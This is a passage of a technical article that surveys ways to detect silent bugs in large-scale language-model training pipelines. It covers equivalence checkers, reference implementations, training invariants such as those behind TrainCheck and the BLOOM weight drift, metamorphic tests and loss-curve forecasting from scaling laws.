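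A model with hundreds of billions of weights is too large for the solver, so Lu and colleagues cut the graphs into stages at tensors with known lineage. They prove each stage equivalent assuming its inputs match, then check that earlier stages establish that assumption. They also shrink the tensors. Every entry in a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to a different row and column, so a proof for small matrices can cover large ones. Each sum in the small product still needs at least two terms, because a single term would involve no addition. They prove that equivalence at the reduced size implies equivalence at full size for the kinds of operation they treat.

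TrainVerify took 8 hours on a 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory to verify a plan for training Llama3-405B on 8,192 processors, and 9 hours for DeepSeek-V3-671B on 2,048. Lu and colleagues reproduced 14 known faults in plans for a smaller Llama model, and TrainVerify caught each within a minute. It also found previously unreported faults in the nnScaler framework. In one, nnScaler split a long text between processors without splitting the numbers that encode each token's position, so every piece looked like the beginning of a text.

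### What the proof takes for granted

Lu and colleagues' proof covers the plan but not the kernels, communication libraries, memory buffer management or floating-point rounding involved in executing it. They also assume that the logical plan is correct. If that plan averages the two micro-batch means in the earlier example, it gives a loss of 1.5 instead of the intended 1.1. A parallel plan that also gives 1.5 would pass, and a developer who corrected only the parallel plan would receive a counterexample.

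nnScaler produces both plans, which weakens the comparison further. Lu and colleagues say that its tracing faithfully captures the operations in the model's code. If it misread an operation, however, both plans could contain the same mistake and still be equivalent. TrainVerify also does not trace the distributed code that finally runs. It derives the parallel plan from nnScaler's internal graph, and for the size of the gradient, which the distributed system computes outside that graph, it adds its own version of the calculation. The result therefore depends on the running code agreeing with the plan.

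Some departures from the logical plan are deliberate. DeepSeek-V3 contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers often restrict the router to experts on certain machines to reduce communication, although the logical plan has no such restriction. TrainVerify lets a user substitute the unrestricted version before making the comparison. This is sensible, but it means that the reference program alone doesn't determine what counts as an error. Somebody has decided that this mismatch is acceptable based on what the designers intended.

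### Rewriting graphs and comparing frameworks

Other checkers replace the solver with rewriting rules. One rule might state that splitting a matrix, multiplying the pieces and adding the results gives the same answer as multiplying the whole matrix. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, a system that puts a single-device graph and a distributed graph into one data structure that groups equivalent expressions. Scalify applies rules until they add nothing new. If the outputs of both graphs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent.

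Scalify verified graphs as large as Llama-3.1-405B's within minutes on an ordinary machine, partly by reusing its analysis across layers with the same structure. Zulkifli and colleagues say that TrainVerify's approach can take days on very large models, although Lu and colleagues report at most nine hours for theirs. Zulkifli and colleagues also object that the solver's methods can be fragile, that many production frameworks do not keep the lineage TrainVerify needs, and that a failed proof can be hard to trace to the part of the program that breaks the equivalence. Scalify found five previously unknown bugs in two Amazon frameworks and detected 17 of 19 bugs reproduced from earlier studies.

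Checking array shapes would not have caught one Amazon bug. The code treated an array ordered first by token position and then by text as though it were ordered first by text. The dimensions are the same under both interpretations, so the program raised no error even though the numbers were in the wrong places.

A failed comparison is weaker evidence of an error in Scalify than in TrainVerify. Zulkifli and colleagues say Scalify's rewrite rules are sound, so a match establishes equivalence. But Scalify can miss a sequence of rewrites that would have shown two graphs to be equivalent, so an unverified graph needs investigation before anyone calls it wrong.

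Both systems compare versions of a model within one framework. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead compares Hugging Face's Transformers with vLLM, a program for running trained models quickly. For GPT-2, an older language model, the two programs store the same weight matrix in different orientations and multiply by it using different operations, so the comparison can't rely on a record of how one version was derived from the other. The paper's system, Emerge, runs both programs, looks for matching intermediate values, and proposes rules that would explain the matches. It found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new issues that developers confirmed.

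Emerge uses a solver to prove a proposed rule where it can. For kernels whose internals it cannot analyse, it tests the rule on random inputs, which a false rule could pass. It also handles only inference graphs, which do not include gradients. Two frameworks could therefore produce matching outputs at inference while one computes the wrong gradient in training.

Zhan and colleagues contrast this with earlier rewrite-based work, which used handwritten rules for distributed versions of one implementation. According to Wen and colleagues, Entangle (2026) verifies that a distributed model refines its sequential model. In program verification, refinement usually means that a program's behaviour stays within what a more abstract version allows.

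### References from outside the code under test

Comparing two versions inside one framework can miss errors when the model is new, because every setting and every parallel plan may use the same newly added layer code. Wen and colleagues therefore don't let the code under test produce any of the five kinds of reference used in Plumbline, their system for validating training at Amazon.

| Kind of reference | What the checks compare with it |
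|---|---|
| Files in the model's official release | Tokens and the positions that count towards the loss, the model's configuration, the loaded and exported weights |
| The framework's declarations and the published recipe | The installed library versions, whether a full run follows its recipe and stays stable |
| Closed-form results | Sums and other exchanges between processors, for which a formula gives the answer |
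| An independent implementation or recomputation | The loss and gradients of one training step, the optimizer's update |
| The run's saved state | The state after the run stops and resumes |

Only the fourth kind is a reference implementation in the sense of a second program that carries out the computation. To check the gradients, Wen and colleagues train the first few layers of the released model for one step, choosing enough layers to include every type. The reference is the model's published implementation, usually Hugging Face's code. It runs in 32-bit arithmetic on a CPU, one document at a time, so it uses none of the framework's fast kernels or its methods for splitting the model and packing documents. They repeat the comparison under each setting listed as supported in the framework's documentation, and allow for a measured amount of numerical noise.

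Wen and colleagues scanned 13 combinations of five models and three frameworks in September and October 2026. A coding agent chose and ran the checks under fixed pass-or-fail rules, and a human reviewer confirmed each problem. Of the 61 problems found, 32 were silent. Developers had fixed or received reports of 42 of the 61, including 8 that Wen and colleagues were the first to report.

The breakdown by check suggests that a pipeline needs more than a second implementation of the model. The gradient comparison found 10 problems before any other check did, and 6 of them were silent. Checks on the surrounding stages, such as data preparation, saving and optimizer updates, were the first to find another 26, of which 23 were silent. Eleven of those 23 were differences between the framework's tokens or loss masks and the official ones. These figures credit each problem only to the check that found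 it first, and they cannot include faults that every check missed. Even so, comparing the data with files that came with the model found more silent problems first than comparing gradients with a second implementation did.

### When there is no second program, or it has the same fault

Wen and colleagues reached no verdict on the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model had no published implementation for the gradient check to use, and its inference code could not be used instead because it covers only the forward pass. They could still check parts such as the tokens against the released files.

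A second implementation is least likely to exist for the parts specific to a model, such as its form of attention or its number format, because new models bring new kinds of layer. Of the 61 problems, 28 appeared in such parts. A team writing a second implementation would have to work either from a paper, and face every ambiguity in the written algorithm again, or from the first implementation, and risk copying the fault it is looking for.

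A published implementation may not help either. If the framework runs the same Hugging Face code as the reference, comparing the two cannot detect a bug in that code. Similarly, testers often run a library function on a CPU and a GPU and compare the results, but this can miss an error if both versions rest on the same mistaken idea of what the function should do.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 30 of which could not have been detected by comparing CPU and GPU results. Of the 31, 23 had survived for more than three years. The paper's system, TransFuzz, starts from 7,466 old bug reports. A language model extracts the circumstances of a known bug, looks for functions that do a similar job, and writes a test with its own criterion for a correct result.

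The figure of 30 in 31 overstates how badly the comparison does at catching arithmetic errors, because many of the bugs were not in arithmetic. Seven involved incorrect messages, one made a function slow, and 14 fell into a general category for functions that did not work as expected. Two of the four wrong outputs came from functions that report whether a feature is available. But the GPU also offered no independent check on the bugs in addcmul and add, two basic arithmetic functions, or in the gradient of hardswish, a function that some networks apply between layers.

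Two versions can also disagree when neither is wrong. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an attention function had different gradients depending on whether PyTorch compiled the code first. PyTorch's developers initially gave the report of this difference high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they decided that it was an acceptable numerical difference caused by the compiler's optimisations.

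A disagreement also doesn't show which program to correct, because even a widely trusted reference can be wrong. Hugging Face's Transformers supplies most of the model code that Wen and colleagues use as a reference, and its Trainer averaged micro-batch losses incorrectly until October 2024. Wen and colleagues check the loss with a separate calculation, so they would not inherit that fault. For the model code, they use a version "with its known fixes". This precaution is reasonable, but it works only for flaws that someone has already discovered, perhaps by means other than this comparison.

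### Independently written stacks

One way to reduce shared faults is to make the second program as separate as possible. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) trained the same model with PyTorch and with numbat, a framework they wrote in the programming language Zig that uses no other libraries at runtime. They adapted Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to 168,574 medical questions and answers by training a few added matrices while keeping the original weights fixed. Both programs read the same data and the same configuration file, which overrode each framework's defaults.

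Tran and Dang compared the two programs' arithmetic, their weights after loading, the exact tokens each made from a record, and their loss on held-out text during training. Before any training, both programs gave a loss of 3.672389. Over 42 evaluations during training, their losses differed by 0.134% on average, and neither was consistently higher. The typical sizes of their gradients also agreed to about 0.1%, which matters because two programs could reach similar losses by taking different steps.

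Comparing implementations exposed 17 faults. Two were ordinary numerical errors in the training code, and fixing them changed the held-out loss by 0.0003. The largest fault was in the conversation template, the text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. One program used a generic template instead of the one Qwen3 was trained on. Correcting it changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much. A test that passed the same tokens to both frameworks would have missed this fault, because it occurred before either framework received the tokens.

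Tran and Dang distinguish three ways implementations can be independent. Two programs may have separate kernels and gradient code, which makes a shared arithmetic mistake unlikely. They may share that code but have separately written training loops, or they may run in languages that manage memory and schedule work differently. Tran and Dang called numbat from six languages, but they do not count this as six tests of its arithmetic, since all six used the same kernels. Using several languages did expose other faults. For example, numbat kept a separate on/off setting for gradient calculation in each operating-system thread. Go can move a task between threads, so a forward pass could begin with gradients on and continue with them off.

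They conclude that four faults could be found only by changing languages. Their table supports this for three of them. The fourth was an evaluation that ran without the added matrices, and according to the table, comparing losses also exposed it. They reconstructed the table from development records and acknowledge that a proper test would reintroduce each fault and run every check against it.

The final agreement shows that a new program can reproduce PyTorch's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that PyTorch was right. The faults that Tran and Dang describe in detail were in numbat or in the programs built on it, and they corrected these faults until the results matched. When results differed, they looked for a fault in numbat first. The experiment also used only one random seed, one small model and 32-bit arithmetic. It did not split the training of a single model across processors, so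 the double all-reduce in DeepSeek-V4-Flash could not have occurred there.

Separately written programs can also contain the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's 1986 study showed. Tran and Dang's programs shared a configuration file, which could introduce the same error into both. If the file specified the wrong average, two programs that followed it correctly would agree on the wrong result. When the programs disagreed about the conversation template, neither could show on its own which one to correct, so the template that came with Qwen3 was needed to settle the question.

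MLPerf Training, a benchmark in which companies compete to train given models quickly, defines correct training by agreement. Wen and colleagues report that entries in its closed division must be mathematically equivalent to a reference implementation. Companies may use faster kernels or divide the work differently, but they may not gain speed by training with an easier algorithm. Because the rule makes the reference the standard before anyone submits an entry, a company whose program differs cannot argue that the reference should change to match it.

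Treating departures from the reference as errors works for a competition even if the reference has a flaw, because every entrant trains with the same flaw and the organisers can still compare their speeds. A company that intends to use the trained model gains much less from matching the reference. If the reference gives some tokens nine times the weight they should have, the company's model trains with that incorrect weighting, even if many other programs match the reference too.

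## Errors as violations of properties every correct run must have

A disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong, and a new model may have no second program to compare. An error can instead be defined as a violation of an invariant, a rule that every correct training run must obey, whatever weights it ought to produce. For example, if two processors hold copies of the same weight, the copies must stay equal.

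Invariants suit training because they concern how a pipeline works rather than which weights it produces. Runs with different seeds produce different weights, but the copies of the weights within each run must agree. An engineer can also check an invariant during the real run, at a scale where a one-processor reference would not fit in memory. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training with Confidence* that the operations underlying training follow strict rules, and that training seems too random for exact rules only when people judge it by high-level results such as the loss.

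### Properties that follow from mathematics

A gradient is a rate of change, so a tester can check it by moving a weight slightly and measuring what happens to the loss. For a small number h, the gradient for a weight θ should be close to the finite difference

(L(θ + h) − L(θ − h)) / 2h.

For the softplus function discussed earlier, log(1 + e^x), the finite difference at x = 1 with h = 0.01 is 0.731. The correct derivative also gives 0.731, but the mistaken one, 1/(1 + e^x), gives 0.269. At x = 0 both derivatives give 0.5, so a tester who tried only that point would miss the mistake. A proof covers every x but takes far more work than evaluating a function twice.

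The check evaluates the loss two more times for each weight, so it is too slow to run on every weight in a large model. If h is very small, rounding error obscures the difference. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a library of 18 checks for PyTorch models, one of which makes this comparison on a 64-bit copy of the model. Gwardys also wrote 20 small programs with typical silent faults, including one with a hand-written gradient that left out a factor. The library detected this fault, but training on a single batch to see whether the loss fell did not.

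A finite-difference check compares the gradient with whatever loss the code computes. If the code averages the losses of micro-batches A and B to 1.5 instead of 1.1, the gradient still passes the check because it is correct for that wrong loss.

The loss before training also has a predictable value. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it should be near 10.8, the loss from assigning every token equal probability. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Andrej Karpathy recommends checking that the initial loss matches −log(1/n) for n classes (quoted in Molas, 2023). In Skeptric's *Makemore Subreddits*, a small model that invents names for online forums started with a loss of 29.86 instead of the expected 3.64 because poorly chosen initial weights had made it confident in wrong answers.

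A high initial loss is not always a mistake, however. Gwardys found that two widely used families of image classifier, EfficientNet and MNASNet, started at two to six times the expected loss when set up for ten classes, and called this a questionable default. The check also doesn't apply to an already trained model. And it misses many errors, because a model that guesses evenly has a loss of 10.8 whatever the right tokens are. Scrambled data would pass, and so would the faulty averaging of micro-batches, since the mean of several 10.8s is 10.8 however the code weights them.

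### Relations between two runs

Someone who does not know what a program should output may still know how two of its outputs should be related. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 can check that it equals the sine of π − 1.3. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces this method, called metamorphic testing, to 1998. The tester runs the program on one input, transforms the input in a chosen way, runs the program again and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. The tester can use the same relation on any number of inputs without knowing the correct output for any of them.

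One such relation in training is that splitting a batch into micro-batches should not change the result, apart from rounding. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes a violation. DeepSpeed averaged the gradients across processors before each processor had added the gradient from its last micro-batch, which therefore never reached the other processors.

The report compares two ten-step runs on two GPUs with the same seed, data order and batch size of 64. One run used 16 micro-batches per GPU in each step and the other used 4, so the fault affected a sixteenth of the batch in the first and a quarter in the second. Their training losses were 6.896 and 6.999, respectively. After the fix, they were 6.9057 and 6.9059. One original loss was therefore too low and the other too high, and the gap between them could not have shown the correct loss. The survey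 *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) treats a violated relation as a test failure that may need further analysis.

Checking a property of a single run exposed the same fault sooner. The processors' gradient totals must be identical after averaging, but in a test with one training step, their sizes were 0.2206 and 0.2123. After the fix, both were 0.1942.

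Relations can also hold between the examples in one batch. When a trained classifier labels several images together, its answer for one should not depend on the others. Gwardys' library replaces one example and checks that the remaining outputs stay the same. This check exposed a fault in GCViT, an image classifier in the timm library. The model cuts each image into windows and gives every window some information about the whole image. With two images, A and B, and two windows each, the windows come in the order A, A, B, B, but the code supplied the information in the order A, B, A, B, so half the windows received information about the wrong image. Changing one function call reduced the discrepancy in the outputs from as much as 0.01 to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

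*Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Fang, 2025) applies relations to the structure of whole models, comparing training loss, gradients, memory use and speed. It found seven bugs that existing methods could not find, but all seven involved wasted resources or slow execution, so they don't show that such relations catch wrong arithmetic that other tests miss.

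### Properties that follow from a stage's purpose

Some invariants follow from the purpose of a pipeline stage. A checkpoint lets a run stop and continue, so a resumed run must start from exactly the state that the pipeline saved. That state includes the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. If the pipeline restores only the weights, Adam restarts with its averages at zero, and the next update differs from the one an uninterrupted run would have made.

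A data loader's purpose supports a similar rule. According to Argonne National Laboratory (2026), the same seed, data files and mixing weights must give the same batch in every run. Argonne's engineers maintain their own version of a PyTorch training library and merged 46 sets of outside changes in seven weeks. After each one, they run 50 training steps and require the loss, gradient size and peak memory to match an earlier baseline exactly. Any change in those results fails the test, so it would flag even a correction to the arithmetic, and it would miss a fault already in the baseline.

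Some rules are invariants only with a precondition, a statement of when they apply. Training code normally clears the old gradients before computing new ones, and DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* describes a fault that skipped this under certain settings, so gradients from earlier steps piled up. But gradient accumulation deliberately keeps gradients from one micro-batch to the next, so "clear the gradients before every backward pass" is false as a general rule.

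### The drift in BLOOM-176B

In 2022 Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs for about three and a half months. The engineers had split most of the weight matrices between processors. The layer-normalization weights, which rescale numbers inside the network and make up less than 1% of the model, were small enough for every processor in a group to keep a full copy. The pipeline did not copy these weights between processors after each step. The copies were supposed to stay equal because they started with the same values and received the same updates.

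The fault was in gradient clipping, which scales the gradient down when its overall size exceeds a limit. The code should count a copied weight only once when measuring the overall size, but scale the gradient of every copy when clipping. Jiang and colleagues explain that DeepSpeed's optimizer applied the count-once rule to both steps, so it clipped the copied weights' gradients only on the first processor of each group.

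Suppose two processors each hold a copy of a weight equal to 1, the gradient is 0.2, the learning rate is 0.1 and clipping should halve the gradient. Under the plain update rule, the first processor clips the gradient and moves its copy to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The second uses the unclipped gradient and moves its copy to 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, so from then on the two processors compute with different networks.

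The loss showed nothing unusual. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes the optimizer as "written in the last moment" but the training itself as "surprisingly smooth". The developers noticed the drift after ten days, while investigating another problem. Jiang and colleagues give figures of between 4 and 12 days for the diagnosis and repair. The changes listed in DeepSpeed's repair include "Also clip all tp rank parameters", meaning the copies on every processor in the group.

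Jiang and colleagues reproduced the drift in a small language model to measure its effect, then merged the copies, as developers must before releasing a model. Merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

The run violated the invariant that copies of a weight must be equal on all processors that share the layer. Checking this doesn't require knowing the correct value, and the check would have failed at the first step after clipping began. But if the code had skipped clipping on every processor, the copies would have stayed equal and the check would have passed, even though every copy received the wrong update.

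### How TrainCheck infers invariants

A rule such as "copies must be equal" is easy to write after an error has occurred. Jiang and colleagues argue that developers cannot write and maintain such rules by hand for libraries that change so fast. Their system, TrainCheck, infers the rules from example pipelines that people believe to be correct.

TrainCheck first wraps the library functions, model and optimizer in the example programs, and logs each call and each change to the weights. It stores a hash of each weight array instead of the array itself. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice differs whenever the array does.

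TrainCheck then looks for five types of pattern. Two values may always be equal, one event may always occur during another, or several calls may always come in a fixed order. The other two types concern a call's arguments and outputs. TrainCheck treats each pattern it finds somewhere in the log as a hypothesis, then searches the whole log for cases where the hypothesis holds and cases where it fails.

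Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with three log entries:

| Entry | Weights | Processor | Hash | Split between processors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer normalization | 0 | 411977 | No |
| 2 | Layer normalization | 1 | 411977 | No |
| 3 | A bias in another layer | 1 | 650462 | Yes |

Entries 1 and 2 match, which suggests the hypothesis that weights are equal. The hypothesis fails for entries 1 and 3, and for 2 and 3, so TrainCheck looks for conditions that hold for the matching pair but not for the others. It drops the condition that the arrays are on a GPU, because all three are. The resulting precondition is that the entries must have the same name, come from the same step and different processors, and belong to weights that are not split.

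TrainCheck discards a hypothesis if it can find no precondition that separates the successes from the failures, but not just because the hypothesis usually fails. In the traces for BLOOM, the equality hypothesis held once for every 38 failures, so a method that kept only frequent patterns would have discarded this important rule.

Finally, TrainCheck monitors a new run and reports any violation of a rule whose precondition is true. For BLOOM, it learned the rule from a run on two GPUs with a different optimizer that had no separate clipping function. Clipping began at the second step of the reproduced run, and TrainCheck reported the fault at the third. Because it compares hashes, a difference of 10⁻⁸ in one value was enough to trigger the report.

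### How much TrainCheck catches

Jiang and colleagues first studied 88 silent errors, 70 of them from GitHub reports. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32%, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, compilers for 8% and other causes for 4%. They excluded cases without a clear diagnosis, so these shares may not hold for silent errors in general.

Jiang and colleagues then reproduced 20 errors, 6 from the study and 14 new ones. They also ran the corrected version of each program and did not count alarms that a detector raised on that version too. TrainCheck detected 18 of the errors, each within one training iteration of the point where the fault took effect. Detectors that looked for spikes, stalled trends or anomalies in measures such as loss and accuracy found 2 between them, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. A checker of array shapes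 found 1.

In one of the two errors TrainCheck missed, the code miscounted the total number of steps and the run stopped early. Each step was correct, and TrainCheck does not track ordinary numbers such as a step count. In the other, the code saved an incomplete checkpoint. A rule that the saved weights must match those in memory, which follows from the purpose of a checkpoint, would probably have caught this error.

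The result also depends on the choice of examples. The invariants for the main test came from official examples for the library at fault. When Jiang and colleagues instead picked five tutorials at random, the detection rate for the 18 errors fell to 76%. One error involved a mixture-of-experts network, which only 1 of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials used.

TrainCheck also helped diagnose six previously unexplained bugs. Users had already reported the symptoms, and in three of the six the program hung or stopped with an error message, so these cases are weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed. TrainCheck cannot analyse code that PyTorch's compiler has optimised, or look inside kernels written in lower-level languages. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes compilers as a critical but understudied source of silent errors.

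### Inherited habits and legitimate novelty

A property that holds in every example run may still not be one that every correct run must have. In one of the six new cases, a user's model had stopped learning because the optimizer held weights that the model no longer used. TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 reflected the real problem. Of the other 48, 26 were reports that the program never called ReLU, the function max(0, x), and 7 concerned constants such as a dropout rate of 0.5. The example pipeline had used ReLU and that dropout rate, but the user's model did not need to.

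Jiang and colleagues say that such alarms are easy to dismiss, and across 63 training programs they measured false-positive rates below 2% when they inferred the invariants from five or six examples. But six examples can produce about 3,000 invariants. If the rate is a share of invariants, 2% would mean 60 false alarms, although Jiang and colleagues recommend checking only about 100 of the most important invariants. The 63 programs were also tutorials, which tend to follow common practice. A research team trying a new optimizer or layer type would depart from the examples more often, and deliberately.

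Faults in the examples cause the opposite problem. Before October 2024, examples that used the default loss in Hugging Face's Trainer averaged micro-batches incorrectly, so no system could have learned from those examples that the averaging was wrong. Inferring checks can also go wrong in ordinary software. In *FlyCatcher*, Souza (2026) inferred 334 runtime checks from software tests and could confirm 300 of them as correct.

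Hand-written rules still have exceptions. When Gwardys first tested a collection of healthy models, 21 failed, which led to seven corrections in the library. After those corrections, 4 of 103 models still failed. GCViT failed because of its real fault, another failure was a false alarm, and the other two models broke a rule by design. CLIP, for instance, learns by comparing every image in a batch with every caption, so its outputs have to depend on the other examples in the batch. Many more models drew warnings because their designers had initialized some layers to zero, which leaves the weights behind those layers with no gradient at the first step.

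In each case Gwardys had to decide by hand whether the finding was a defect or a design choice, based on what the model's designers intended. Jiang and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, describe training invariants as "semantic rules about expected internal behavior", and most of them do depend on what the designers expect. One exception is that a finite difference has to match the gradient of a smooth function in any pipeline. Copies of a weight, however, have to match only if somebody meant them to be copies. Some training methods deliberately let processors' copies drift apart and average them occasionally.

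### How far a partial specification reaches

A run can satisfy every property on a list and still be wrong. Suppose a team trains a chatbot with the wrong conversation template, as happened in Tran and Dang's experiment. The gradients still match their finite differences, the copies of the model stay equal, the run resumes exactly where it stopped, and dividing the batch differently doesn't change the result. These checks pass because none of them tests the template.

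Gwardys measured how much a list of this sort leaves out. On 191 models not used to develop it, the library caught 78% of deliberately inserted faults, compared with 40% for an older set of checks. But the faults were of kinds that the checks were designed to find. A test on a model and one batch could catch only 3 of 28 real PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow, and only 3 of the 18 errors that Jiang and colleagues had published. Most of the others were in the surrounding code, which a check on the model alone does not cover. TrainCheck caught many of those by monitoring the run, so a longer list that covers more stages does help.

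A defender can reply that a partial specification, such as the definition of the C language, is still a specification. The reply is right about violations, because once a property is known to apply, a single violation shows that the run went wrong, even if nobody can say what the weights should have been and even if the model works well. The drift between copies in BLOOM, for example, was an error from the day it began.

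Passing a list of invariants supports only the claim that the pipeline did not make the errors on the list, and tool qualification needs a broader claim. The list can be complete for a single operation. For example, only one gradient agrees with the slope of the loss in every direction. For a whole pipeline, the list would also have to specify which tokens count, what the loss averages over, which template the data use and what learning rate applies at each step. It would then be a written statement of the intended algorithm, and someone would have to know what was intended before writing it.

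## Errors as departures from the expected loss curve

Few teams write down everything their pipeline should do, but nearly all watch the training loss, which the pipeline already computes at every step. The loss depends on the data, code, settings and hardware, so a team that knows what the loss should be can call any departure from that value an error without listing the properties each part must have.

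Nobody can forecast a large language model's individual weights, but its loss is often predictable. The loss averages over many tokens and falls regularly as models grow and train on more text. A large run that follows the same recipe as the small runs used to make a forecast should therefore match that forecast. If it doesn't, something changed between the small runs and the large one, even if nobody yet knows what. The forecast is useful to developers because a fault that makes a model learn less should leave it with a higher loss.

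### Forecasting a large run from small ones

A forecast usually starts from a scaling law, a formula that developers fit to the final losses of many runs. A common form, from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on the Chinchilla model, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the final loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because even a perfect predictor cannot always know which word comes next. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. Developers train small models of several sizes on several amounts of text, find the five constants that fit the results best, and insert the N and D of the large run.

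This example uses made-up constants that keep the arithmetic easy: E = 1.7, A = 300, B = 900 and a = b = 1/3. Every run uses 27 tokens per weight.

| Weights | Tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.4 billion | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 billion | 27 billion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 8 billion | 216 billion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 64 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1.85 |

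A team that had trained only the first three models would see the loss fall by 0.6 and then by 0.3. If each eightfold increase in size lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, the next will lower it by 0.15, so the forecast for the largest model is 1.85.

OpenAI described a forecast like this in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a similar law, with the amount of computation in place of N and D, to models that used 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4. It reported that the law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code outside the training data.

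Small errors in the small runs become larger errors in the forecast. If the 8-billion-weight model had finished at 2.02 instead of 2.0, the same method would give a forecast of about 1.89 for the largest model. A team whose large run finished at 1.89 could not tell from that number alone whether the run was faulty or the original forecast of 1.85 was slightly off. The team would get that number only after paying for the whole run.

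### Putting loss curves on one line

The path to the final loss is predictable too. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained models of different sizes, each on roughly the amount of data that makes the best use of its computation. They plotted each curve against x, the fraction of training completed, and rescaled the loss to

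ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E),

where L(x) is the loss at that point and L(1) is the final loss. Every rescaled curve ends at 1. Qiu and colleagues found that the rest of the curves also fell onto a single line, which they call collapse.

The made-up scaling law shows why. Suppose the learning rate stays constant, so that a run one eighth of the way through is equivalent to a complete run on an eighth of the data. The data term is then twice its final value. The 1-billion-weight model's loss is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 above E, compared with 0.6 at the end, a ratio of 1.5. The 8-billion-weight model's loss is 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45 above E, compared with 0.3 at the end, again a ratio of 1.5. The model's size cancels out because both terms shrink in the same proportion from the smaller model to the larger one.

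Qiu and colleagues found that when the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled loss curves of different models agreed more closely than the unscaled curves of one model trained with different seeds. This held for up to the last half of training. Dividing each run's loss by its final value removes much of the variation between seeds, because a run whose loss is slightly high late in training also tends to finish slightly high. An engineer can therefore detect smaller departures from the expected curve than the variation between unscaled runs would allow.

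A loss curve can also depart from the expected curve when the code works correctly. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave every model the same learning rate instead of adjusting it to the model's width. The curves separated, even among small models whose final losses were almost identical. The pipeline correctly carried out settings that scaled badly, so the departure would count as an error only if the reference were the best achievable curve.

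Their transformers had only about 10 to 80 million weights and predicted chess moves or image data. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested language models with up to 3.9 billion weights. They found that the curves collapse if the models have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per weight and the same AdamW timescale. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so the effect of old updates fades. The timescale,

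τ = 1/(ηλT),

is roughly how long an update's effect lasts, as a fraction of the run. Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the shrinking and T is the number of steps. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse, because these quantities differ between the models. That is no evidence of a fault in Meta's code.

The theory behind the common line is incomplete. Qiu and colleagues derived that the curves collapse only if E is subtracted first, and they found the same in their experiments. Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by dividing by the final loss without subtracting anything, and left the reason to future work. The conditions for collapse may also be looser than Bergsma and colleagues proposed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes four models that followed nearly identical rescaled curves.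 All four trained on 22 trillion tokens, although the largest had nearly ten times as many weights as the smallest.

### A fault in the Celerity run

Bergsma and colleagues used collapse to find a fault while training Celerity, a family of language models. The loss of one model, which had 1.8 billion weights and was to be trained on 234 tokens per weight, rose suddenly late in training. Even after smoothing, the rise was visible only after 90% of training. But when they compared the model's rescaled curve with that of a 500-million-weight model, the two had begun to separate at about 60%.

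The earlier date of the separation coincided with a restart of the job on a new allocation of computing resources, so Bergsma and colleagues tested different batch sizes and measured how far each run departed from the reference curve, instead of looking for repeated text in the last part of the data. The cause was a numerical problem in the loss kernel that occurred only with certain micro-batch sizes. They repaired the kernel and restarted from before the separation, and the new run followed the reference closely.

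This is good evidence that a numerical forecast can expose a silent fault. An engineer looking only for a rising loss would have seen nothing wrong for nearly a third of the run.

However, the comparison could not reveal a fault that raised the loss by the same percentage from the beginning. Nobody knows the final loss of an unfinished run, so Bergsma and colleagues chose the divisor that best aligned the new curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. A larger divisor would have cancelled the increase. They could see the kernel fault because it took effect after the aligned part of the curve.

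Other Celerity curves departed from the line for a different reason. Late in training at 234 tokens per weight, the larger models improved more than expected on their training text, while their loss on held-out text stayed as expected. This difference helped the team decide where to look, but a training loss below the forecast does not by itself show that any part of the pipeline malfunctioned.

### When developers treat a spike as a fault

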